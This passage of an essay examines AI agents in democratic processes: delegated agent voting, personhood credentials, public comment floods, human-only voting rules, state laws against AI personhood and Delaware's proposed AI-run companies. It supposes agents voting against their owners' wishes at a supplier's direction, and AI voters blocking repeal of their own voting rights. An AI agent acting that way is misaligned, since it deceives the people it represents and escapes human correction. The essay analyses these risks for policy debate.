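Limiting each verified citizen to one agent stops anyone from gaining votes by copying agents, but it leaves much influence with the companies that supply them. In a hypothetical country, a million citizens each have an agent, and 48 per cent of them support a bill while 52 per cent oppose it. If every agent votes as its owner wishes, the bill fails by 40,000 votes. A supplier that wants the bill to pass needs 20,001 agents to vote for it against their owners' wishes. The table assumes that the supplier's customers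 are split in the same proportions as all citizens.

| Supplier's share of all agents | Its customers who oppose the bill | Share of their agents it must turn |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 104,000 | 19.2% |
| 40% | 208,000 | 9.6% |
| 60% | 312,000 | 6.4% |
| 80% | 416,000 | 4.8% |

A supplier with 60 per cent of the market could reverse the result by misrepresenting about one in sixteen of its customers who oppose the bill. Those customers would find out only if they checked how their agents voted on that bill.

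People may not often check what AI writes for them. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their views on political questions, and an AI model wrote a paragraph for them based on what they had said. The researchers asked them to edit it until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23 per cent of the time, mostly in small ways. Some of the paragraphs were no doubt accurate, but as the title suggests, the AI's help distorted how the writers and their opinions came across.

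A supplier can also tilt results without meaning to. When Spangher and colleagues asked AI models to comment on proposed federal rules, most models agreed most often with government and industry and least often with labour unions. Telling a model to play a particular kind of person didn't fix this. An agent with the same leanings would probably follow them when voting on a bill that its owner has never thought about.

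Whoever writes the agents' instructions has influence too. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) includes the instructions for an AI that drafts a policy and revises it after hearing from representatives. The AI is told to change at least one priority by ten percentage points or more in most rounds, unless the current draft is clearly favoured. That might be a good way to keep a discussion moving, but in a legislature it would be a rule of procedure, and members would want to vote on it.

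Lavi expects some of these problems. She worries that someone could manipulate the agents directly, for example through the news they read, and suggests that citizens might choose their agents' sources. Her greatest worry is that only powerful people could build such a system, and they would lose their power if they did. She is less worried about secrecy, because she thinks people now care less about keeping their politics private.

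AI agents that comment, sign petitions or vote for their owners seem to put them at risk of political retaliation. In Prussia and in County Clare, employers and landlords could see how people voted and punish them for it. To act for its owner, an agent needs detailed information about their politics, and anyone who could read its records could punish the owner in the same way.

AI delegates could also vote in DAOs, online organisations whose members vote with tokens. Token holders can often delegate their votes, and Lavi sees DAOs combined with AI agents as one possible route to her system. If each token carries one vote, a holder gains nothing by using more agents, but low turnout could let one supplier's agents decide a vote. Suppose active members vote with 60,000 of an organisation's million tokens, and inactive members have delegated another 200,000 to agents from one supplier. That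 supplier could outvote the active members by more than three to one without owning any tokens.

### How a personhood credential works

The comment campaigns and a system of one agent per citizen both depend on knowing that each participant is a different human. Personhood credentials are meant to prove this without revealing who the participant is. Designs vary, but a typical one has four steps.

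1. *Enrolment.* An issuer, which could be a government or a company, checks that an applicant is a real person who hasn't enrolled before. It might inspect a passport, or scan the applicant's eyes and compare the result with earlier scans.
2. *Issue.* The applicant's phone creates a long secret number. The issuer signs a scrambled version of it digitally, without seeing the number itself.
3. *Anonymous proof.* When a website asks for proof, the phone shows mathematically that it holds a number with the issuer's signature. The proof doesn't reveal the number or which applicant it belongs to.
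4. *Limit per service.* The phone combines the secret number with the website's name to produce a code, and sends the code along with the proof.

The last step is what stops people from signing up twice. If *s* is the secret number and *w* is the website's name, the code is

*t* = *H*(*s*, *w*)

where *H* is a function that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. The same person always gets the same code on the same website, so the website can reject a second account. On another website the code is completely different, and the two sites can't use their codes to work out that they have a user in common.

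A controller with one credential could run a million AI instances and still sign a petition only once. Each signature is tied to one human's credential, which is usually enough for a petition, even though the credential doesn't show that a human wrote anything.

The largest scheme of this kind is World ID, from a company that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded. It scans people's irises with a metal sphere called an Orb. Spain and Kenya have each ordered it to stop scanning at some point because of concerns about personal data. The European Union is requiring each member state to offer its residents a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet mainly carries official identity documents on a phone, but it can also prove a single fact, such as its holder's age, without showing the rest. Gitcoin's Passport is a looser version of the same idea.

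People can rent out their credentials or have them stolen. On the UK Parliament's petitions website, 100,000 signatures are normally enough for a petition to be considered for debate. If people rented out their credentials for £5 each, that many signatures would cost £500,000. Invented email addresses would be far cheaper, but a wealthy industry could afford the credentials and reuse them on other websites. The anonymity that protects honest users would also protect people who rent out their credentials, since officials couldn't contact signers to ask whether they had meant to sign. Schroeder and colleagues suggest making people verify themselves again from time to time, which would at least force the buyer to keep paying.

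They also point out that millions of people online have no identity documents. Scanning bodies instead of documents creates privacy risks, and some people will refuse to be scanned or live too far from a scanner. Dissidents have the most to lose if the anonymity fails. A government that accepted petitions only from credential holders would exclude some real people along with the fake ones.

Issuers would have a lot of power. A dishonest issuer could create credentials for people who don't exist, and outsiders would struggle to notice because the credentials are anonymous. Durham's corporation created freemen in much the same way, but Parliament could respond by opening the admission books to rival candidates. An issuer could also refuse or cancel a critic's credential, shutting them out of every website that required one.

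Having several issuers reduces this power but brings back duplicates. If a website accepts credentials from three issuers, one person can enrol with all three and open three accounts. The issuers could prevent this by comparing their records, but that would mean sharing the personal information the system was supposed to protect. Douceur's result on Sybil attacks implies that this problem has no easy solution.

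### Credentials and voter registers

States already keep lists of distinct humans for elections. A voter register identifies the people who can vote, so only their votes are secret, while a personhood credential hides the holder's identity from the start.

| | Voter register | Personhood credential |
|---|---|---|
| What it establishes | That a named person may vote in a particular place | That the holder is one human |
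| Who can look for false entries | Officials, and often parties and the public | Mainly the issuer |
| What a buyer gets | A promise to vote his way, which a secret ballot hides | The use of the credential itself |
| Who controls it | Election officials, under public law | Whoever runs the scheme |
| Who may be left out | Non-citizens, and citizens who haven't registered | People without documents, a phone or access to a scanner |

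For the history of created voters, the most important difference is between bribing a voter and renting a voter's online credential. A bribed voter can disobey under a secret ballot, but someone who rents a credential can cast the vote himself, leaving its owner no chance to disobey. Estonia, which lets people vote online with state identity cards, reduces this problem by letting them vote again. Only the last online vote counts, and a paper ballot cast at a polling station replaces it. Someone who borrowed a card would therefore also need to keep its owner away from the polls.

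A register also ties people to a place, whereas a basic credential would let 10,000 real people in Texas comment on water heaters in California as though they lived there. The issuer could add proof of residence, but people in smaller places would lose more anonymity. The proof would reveal almost nothing about which of California's 39 million residents you are, but it would narrow you down to one of 400 people if you lived on Fenwick Island.

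Agencies could match comments against the voter register, but this would exclude people who can legally comment even though they cannot vote, including foreign residents and teenagers. It would suit a consultative vote among a town's voters better than a consultation open to anyone.

### Weighing reasons instead of counting comments

If officials looked only at the reasons in the comments, 20,000 copies of a letter would carry no more weight than one. American agencies are already supposed to work somewhat like this. Courts expect them to respond to significant comments, and a comment can be significant even if only one person makes it.

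The study by Spangher and colleagues suggests that agencies take reasons seriously. It covers 42.3 million comments sent to 44 federal agencies between 2016 and 2026, and uses AI models to match them with draft rules, official responses and final rules. Agencies agreed with 25 per cent of the comments they answered, partly agreed with 11 per cent and disagreed with 35 per cent. When an agency added a provision, 26 per cent of the comments matched to it had wording the agency used directly. This doesn't prove that the comments caused the changes, since several people may have suggested the same thing or the agency may already have been considering it.

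AI could still flood this kind of consultation by producing 20,000 different reasons, all of which somebody would have to read. So far, those reasons might not be very good. Only 18 to 30 per cent of the AI-written feedback in the study matched points that human commenters had made. It tended to be general, with less evidence and personal experience. But a campaign with good lawyers could supply the evidence, and a model can easily invent the experience.

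Invented experience is harder to deal with than invented arguments. If a letter points out a mistake in an agency's calculation, staff can check the calculation without knowing who wrote the letter. But a claim that gas fumes make the writer's daughter ill is evidence only if the writer and her daughter exist. An agency could therefore accept arguments from anyone and ask for proof of identity only when a comment relies on personal testimony.

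Agencies also have to decide which comments contain reasons worth reading. At least seven federal agencies use AI tools to help analyse comments, so a model may affect which ones staff look at first. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of comments on AI policy, excluded those shorter than two pages on the grounds that they seldom contain much substance. This removed 10,452 comments, about 80 per cent of them from individuals. The rule was used to select material for research, but a regulator that applied it would mostly hear from organisations. John Stuart Mill's plan for extra votes had the same difficulty, because people who can show good judgement on paper tend to have more education and time.

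Reasons also can't settle every question. People may understand a solar farm perfectly well and still disagree about whether they want to live beside it, and then it matters how many are on each side. In March 2026 an Ohio board refused a permit for one, citing "consistent and substantial opposition" from local governments and residents. Dozens of the comments against it appeared to contain false names or addresses, according to Kowalski, in *Ohio blocks big solar farm, despite apparently fake public comments*. The board acknowledged the problem but said there was substantial opposition anyway. The developer removed the duplicate, anonymous and unverifiable comments and found that nearly half of the rest from nearby towns supported the project. (It had an obvious interest in finding this.)

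Officials who want to know how many people support something would do better to ask a random sample. Brookings suggests that legislators rely more on polls and town meetings as letters become easier to fake. A controller can send any number of letters but can't put invented people into a sample drawn from the voter register. Answers from 1,000 people chosen this way would usually be within about three percentage points of the true figure, whether the district had 50,000 voters or 17 million. But the people chosen would have to answer, and only five of the 172 contacted in Los Angeles did.

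## Reserving political rights for humans

The simplest way to stop copies of an AI from outvoting people is a *human-only rule*, which reserves voting, or legal personhood more broadly, for human beings. If no AI can vote, copying one adds no votes, so officials don't need to control how fast AIs multiply.

Election laws already exclude AI in practice, because they give votes to adult citizens and no AI is a citizen. Some American legislators want to make the exclusion explicit before a judge or a later legislature decides otherwise.

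### Laws against AI personhood

Legal personhood is the ability to hold rights and duties in law. Since 2022, legislators in twelve states have introduced bills to deny it to AI, and four states have passed them, according to AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), a commentary that opposes the bills. Idaho acted first, before ChatGPT existed. The debate there mostly concerned environmentalism and animal rights, and its law lists AI alongside animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. Utah's list is longer and includes plants and the weather.

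Newer bills focus on AI, and some are also meant to settle whether it is conscious. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems "nonsentient". Its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, believes that only humans are made in the image of God, and told reporters that a donkey's ability to speak wouldn't make it human. Missouri's bill would also bar AI systems from being spouses.

| State | What the law or bill does | Where it stands |
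|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Denies personhood to AI, animals, objects and environmental features | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Denies personhood to AI | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Denies personhood to AI and a long list of other things | Law since 2024 |
| Tennessee | Excludes AI from "human being", "life" and "natural person" | Law since 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Denies that AI can be conscious or a person | Passed the House in March 2026, but not law by September |
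| Ohio | Declares AI nonsentient and bars personhood | Introduced in the 2025–26 session |
| Missouri | Declares AI non-sentient and bars personhood and marriage | Introduced in 2025 and again for 2026 |
| Wisconsin | Declares AI non-sentient and bars it from marriage and all other legal rights | Did not pass |
| Kentucky | Confirms that AI is not a person or a shield from criminal liability | Proposed in September 2026 |

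These measures are popular with legislators. Tennessee's measure passed the Senate 26 to 6 and the House 93 to 2 (AI Law Wiki, *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026*, 2026). Oklahoma's House approved its bill 94 to 2 (The Regulatory Review, *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, 2026). The idea also has support beyond religious conservatives. The Kentucky proposal comes from a Democrat, Adrielle Camuel (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

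None of the four laws deals with voting separately, but they rule it out for AI indirectly, because something that isn't a person can hardly be a citizen. According to AI Frontiers, their main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI persons on their own initiative. This could matter in time, because *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (Ehrett, 2026) argues that a lawyer could build a respectable case for AI personhood from existing decisions. The paper notes that American law has traditionally kept rights such as free speech for humans, but that it develops by analogy.

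All four laws are ordinary statutes, so a later legislature could repeal any of them by a simple majority. A constitutional amendment about voting itself, like the one proposed in Delaware, would be much harder to undo.

### The case for a human-only rule

Officials can apply a human-only rule without deciding what counts as one AI voter, because a firm has no AI voters however its AIs are counted. They would have to decide this before they could share votes among copies or make new copies wait to vote.

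People disagree about when human life begins. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* points out that Idaho and Utah, which deny personhood to AI, also have laws declaring embryos to be people. But this dispute doesn't affect who can vote, because every voter is an adult.

Another argument is that the rule keeps responsibility with humans. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports that some lawmakers and legal experts worry a company could escape blame for what its AI did if the AI were a legal person. According to Catholic World News, Pope Leo XIV warned a group of AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility. He also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight.

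This is a better argument against AI personhood than against AI votes. A legislature could give an AI a vote and still hold its maker liable for everything the AI did.

Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, make the broadest case for exclusion. They think humans are entitled to their rights because they have a unified consciousness that lasts over time and can feel pleasure and pain. They argue that today's AI systems are probably not conscious, because of how they are built, and that even a conscious one would have the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood. The swarm-like way these systems run makes the mismatch worse. On this view, the difficulty of counting AI voters is evidence that there are no voters to count.

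That reasoning is fairly persuasive for a chatbot whose conversations share no memories, but much weaker for a single AI that remembers its past and plans its future. Hoel and Aguirre also recommend building AI with as little capacity for consciousness as possible. If developers knew how to do this reliably, a human-only rule would probably not wrong anyone.

### Whom the rule could wrong

Emma, the imaginary AI in Adam Bradley and Bradford Saad's *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, is hard to dismiss this way. She is a working simulation of a human brain, based on scans of thousands of volunteers, and the science of her day strongly suggests she is conscious. She can't vote, own property or choose to enter a contract. Bradley and Saad think this plausibly wrongs her because a rational being with her abilities has a significant interest in having a say in the rules that shape her life.

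They consider several defences her maker might offer for its treatment of her, each of which could also be used to defend a human-only rule.

Bradley and Saad argue that the maker can't make up for what it denies Emma by giving her a pleasant life. They use an example from Eric Schwitzgebel. If you steal $1,000 from a colleague, you can't excuse the theft by pointing out that you once supported her pay rise.

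The maker could also argue that treating Emma fairly would put humanity at risk. Bradley and Saad don't rule this out, but they want a very high standard of proof because people have often committed atrocities against outsiders for the supposed good of their own group. A human-only rule comes closer to meeting that standard than most of what happens to Emma, because it doesn't require anyone to deceive, hurt or delete her, and the danger it guards against follows from simple arithmetic.

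The maker could also train Emma not to want a vote, and then point to her consent. Bradley and Saad reply that consent counts for little when the maker has deceived her and shaped her wishes to get it. Their objection is also a problem for those who would give Emma a vote, because a maker that can train her not to want one can also train her to vote for its favourite candidate. She would need protection from her maker before a vote could give her a say.

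Bostrom and Shulman offer two principles against unfair discrimination. Both apply to two beings with the same abilities and conscious experience. The *Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination* is that they have the same moral status even if one is made of neurons and the other runs on a computer. The *Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination* is that they have the same moral status even if they came into existence differently, for example if one was born and the other was copied.

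Bostrom and Shulman allow possible exceptions. Some philosophers think that relationships can raise a being's moral status, as they may for pets and human babies. Others think a being's status depends partly on what it could easily have been. More importantly for elections, equal moral status doesn't always require equal treatment. Bostrom and Shulman accept special rules on copying, as well as limits on the rights of very capable AIs. They compare these limits to campaign finance laws that restrict billionaires.

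A human-only rule fits these exceptions only partly. If AIs are excluded because they can multiply, the exclusion should end for any AI that can't. Emma is easy to copy, but a digital mind that verifiably could not be copied would have a strong claim to political rights. The rule would also exclude some former voters. Bostrom and Shulman think a person could survive as a simulation of her own brain. If they are right, a citizen who became one would lose her vote despite having the same memories and opinions as the day before.

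### Correcting a mistake

The Regulatory Review objects that each of these laws permanently closes the question of AI personhood while research on AI minds continues. AI Frontiers similarly warns that such laws can be difficult to undo. But mistakenly giving AIs the vote would be harder to correct than mistakenly denying it to them. Humans could later vote to admit AIs they had excluded, whereas a large population of AI voters could vote down a repeal of their own voting rights.

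Groups excluded from the electorate have won the vote, but slowly. John Stuart Mill presented a petition for women's votes to Parliament in 1866, but no British woman could vote in a parliamentary election until 1918, and women didn't get the vote on the same terms as men until 1928. For Emma, who does several million years' worth of thinking for every year outside, a fifty-year delay would be almost unimaginably long.

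*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports an expert survey on whether humans would ever want to admit AIs. The survey ran in February and March 2025 and had 67 respondents: 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, seven professional forecasters, 20 philosophers and other academics, and four people with no specific expertise. It covered only digital minds that have subjective experience and could benefit or suffer at least roughly as much as a typical human.

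For the questions on politics, respondents had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to describe the world ten years later. The experts' own median estimate of the chance of a digital mind by 2040 was 40 per cent.

| Forecast for ten years after the first digital mind | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Share of citizens who believe digital minds exist | 60% |
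| Share who want them to have basic protection from harm | 50% |
| Share who want them to have civil rights as well | 30% |
| Chance that their rights are among the five most contentious issues in U.S. politics | 37.5% |

Only a tenth of those who answered expected most citizens to support civil rights for digital minds. The question gave self-ownership as its example of a civil right, so support for a vote might be lower. Yet the experts' median estimate was a 70 per cent chance that many thousands of digital minds would persistently claim civil rights, such as legal personhood or the vote. But some pointed out that companies would have good reason to train them not to.

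These figures are a rough guide to what interested people thought in early 2025. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who already considered digital minds likely or important. The experts also disagreed widely about political conflict; the middle half of their answers spanned almost 59 percentage points. Still, if the figures are roughly right, human voters would be unlikely to overturn a human-only rule.

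### Contracts and property without a vote

A legislature could give AIs some legal rights but not the vote. The law treats most companies this way. They can own property, make contracts and be sued, but can't vote in public elections. The law also treats many humans this way, including foreign residents.

The idea that an artificial person can have some, but not all, of a human's rights is centuries old. Hoel and Aguirre trace it to Pope Innocent IV, who wrote in about 1250 that a monastery could hold certain rights, but that these differed in kind from a human's because a monastery had no soul.

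Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that advanced AIs should be able to own property and make contracts, because an AI with something to lose has a reason to obey the law. An AI Frontiers commentary adds that this could work even if AIs feel nothing, since an agent that needs money and computing power to reach its goals can respond to a fine without fearing it. When an agent causes harm entirely on its own, courts may struggle to find a human at fault, but the victim could claim against a fund belonging to the agent. The commentary favors narrow bans, such as one on AI voting alone, over a ban on all legal status for AIs. It also suggests that voting might teach AIs to respect democratic norms, but offers no evidence for this.

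AIs that are easy to copy cause trouble even when they can't vote. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) presents a paper by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank, who argues that owners could split a business among many AI entities with very little money in each. Suppose a delivery business has $1 million and one of its vehicles causes a $1 million accident. If the business is a single company, the victim can recover the full $1 million. If the owner has divided it among a hundred AI entities with $10,000 each, the victim can recover only $10,000 from the one responsible, and the owner keeps the rest.

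Requiring each entity to hold a minimum amount of capital doesn't help much, because the owner can change the number of entities in response. Zucca also points out that many entities may run on the same model, so one defect could cause accidents in all of them at once, which makes it harder to share the risk among them. He therefore thinks the model developer's incentives matter most.

Private rights can also lead to political influence, since an agent that can earn and keep money could spend it on elections if the law allowed it. A legislature that chose this middle position would have to decide whether AIs could donate, advertise and lobby, as well as whether they could vote.

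### Companies without human members

Denying personhood to AI leaves a gap, because a company is already a legal person and an AI can run one. Since April 2026 an AI agent called Luna has managed a small shop in San Francisco, where it sets prices and hires staff (Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). Luna is an experiment that still has people behind it, but Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that people could use an LLC to leave an AI in control with no one behind it.

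1. A woman forms an LLC and becomes its only member, which is the LLC's term for an owner.
2. She adopts an *operating agreement*, the company's internal rulebook, under which the company must do whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. She resigns as a member.

The company now has no members, and its software controls a legal person that can own property and sue. Many states dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a set period, often 90 days. Bayern argued that some statutes let the operating agreement override this rule. Another possible method is to set up two companies, each the only member of the other, so that both have a member but neither member is human.

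Other lawyers, including Matthew Scherer, reject Bayern's reading. An operating agreement is a contract between a company's members, so it's doubtful that the agreement can survive when there are none. Legislators wrote these laws for businesses owned by people, and a judge who saw a company with no members would look hard for a reason to dissolve it. Someone must also keep filing the company's papers and paying its fees, although software could probably do both.

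Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, has taken both sides on whether AI agents can start or run companies. According to Government Technology, she told the state's AI commission that an agent probably couldn't start an LLC, because of the "human touches" in Delaware's rules. But in July 2026 she and John Nay, the founder of an AI company, wrote *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026). The article cites Nay's earlier argument that nothing in several states' laws clearly prevents an AI from operating a company with no human in charge. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez want to bring such companies into the open.

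A draft bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create a new type of business, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), for a 30-month trial. An AI agent would manage each AIC. The company would need exactly one member, which could be a human or an ordinary Delaware business but not another AIC, and would dissolve if it had none.

These rules would block Bayern's method, but they may still allow two companies to own each other, with no human owning either. Suppose a man owns an LLC, and the LLC is the member of an AIC. He could create this loop by transferring the LLC to the AIC. The draft bans an AIC only from being a direct member of another AIC, so its wording doesn't clearly forbid this. During the trial, a state committee would have to approve every applicant, and a human would have to represent the AIC's member, so officials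 would have a good chance of noticing the loop. They might miss it if Delaware later opened AICs to everyone on the same terms.

The public would be less likely to notice. The name of each AIC's member would be on record, but the draft exempts participants' submissions to the trial's regulators from Delaware's freedom of information law. On 26 October, James Comer, chairman of the U.S. House Oversight Committee, asked the state for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). By mid-November nobody had introduced the bill.

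In most places a company run by software would still have no vote. But in Fenwick Island, an AIC could own an LLC, the LLC could own a beach house, and the town would give the LLC a vote. A human would have to cast it on the company's behalf. Reserving the vote for natural persons would prevent this, but a law denying personhood to AI would not, because the registered voter would be the LLC.

### One person with many agents

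Even a perfectly enforced human-only rule doesn't limit how many agents one person can direct. A woman with a million agents still has only one vote, but her agents can write to councillors, draft bills and argue with her neighbours. She could also run for mayor and, if elected, let an agent make every decision without breaking the rule.

Hoel and Aguirre propose that every AI system should have a natural person in control of it. That would deal with companies that have no human members, but one person could still control a million systems. Their proposal to register AI systems would be more useful here if the register showed how many systems each person controlled.

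Bostrom and Shulman expect that societies will have to revise campaign finance laws and other rules that assume people find it hard to coordinate. They also suggest limiting people's exposure to extremely persuasive AI, or giving people AI guardians to help them judge what other AIs tell them.

The rule does make things harder for the developer in the invented town. Instead of adding 21 copies to the electorate, he has to change the minds of 11 of the 210 residents who back the other candidate, or about one in nineteen. His agents could talk to all 210 of them every evening for a month, but the residents could stop listening, and the other candidate's backers could send agents too.
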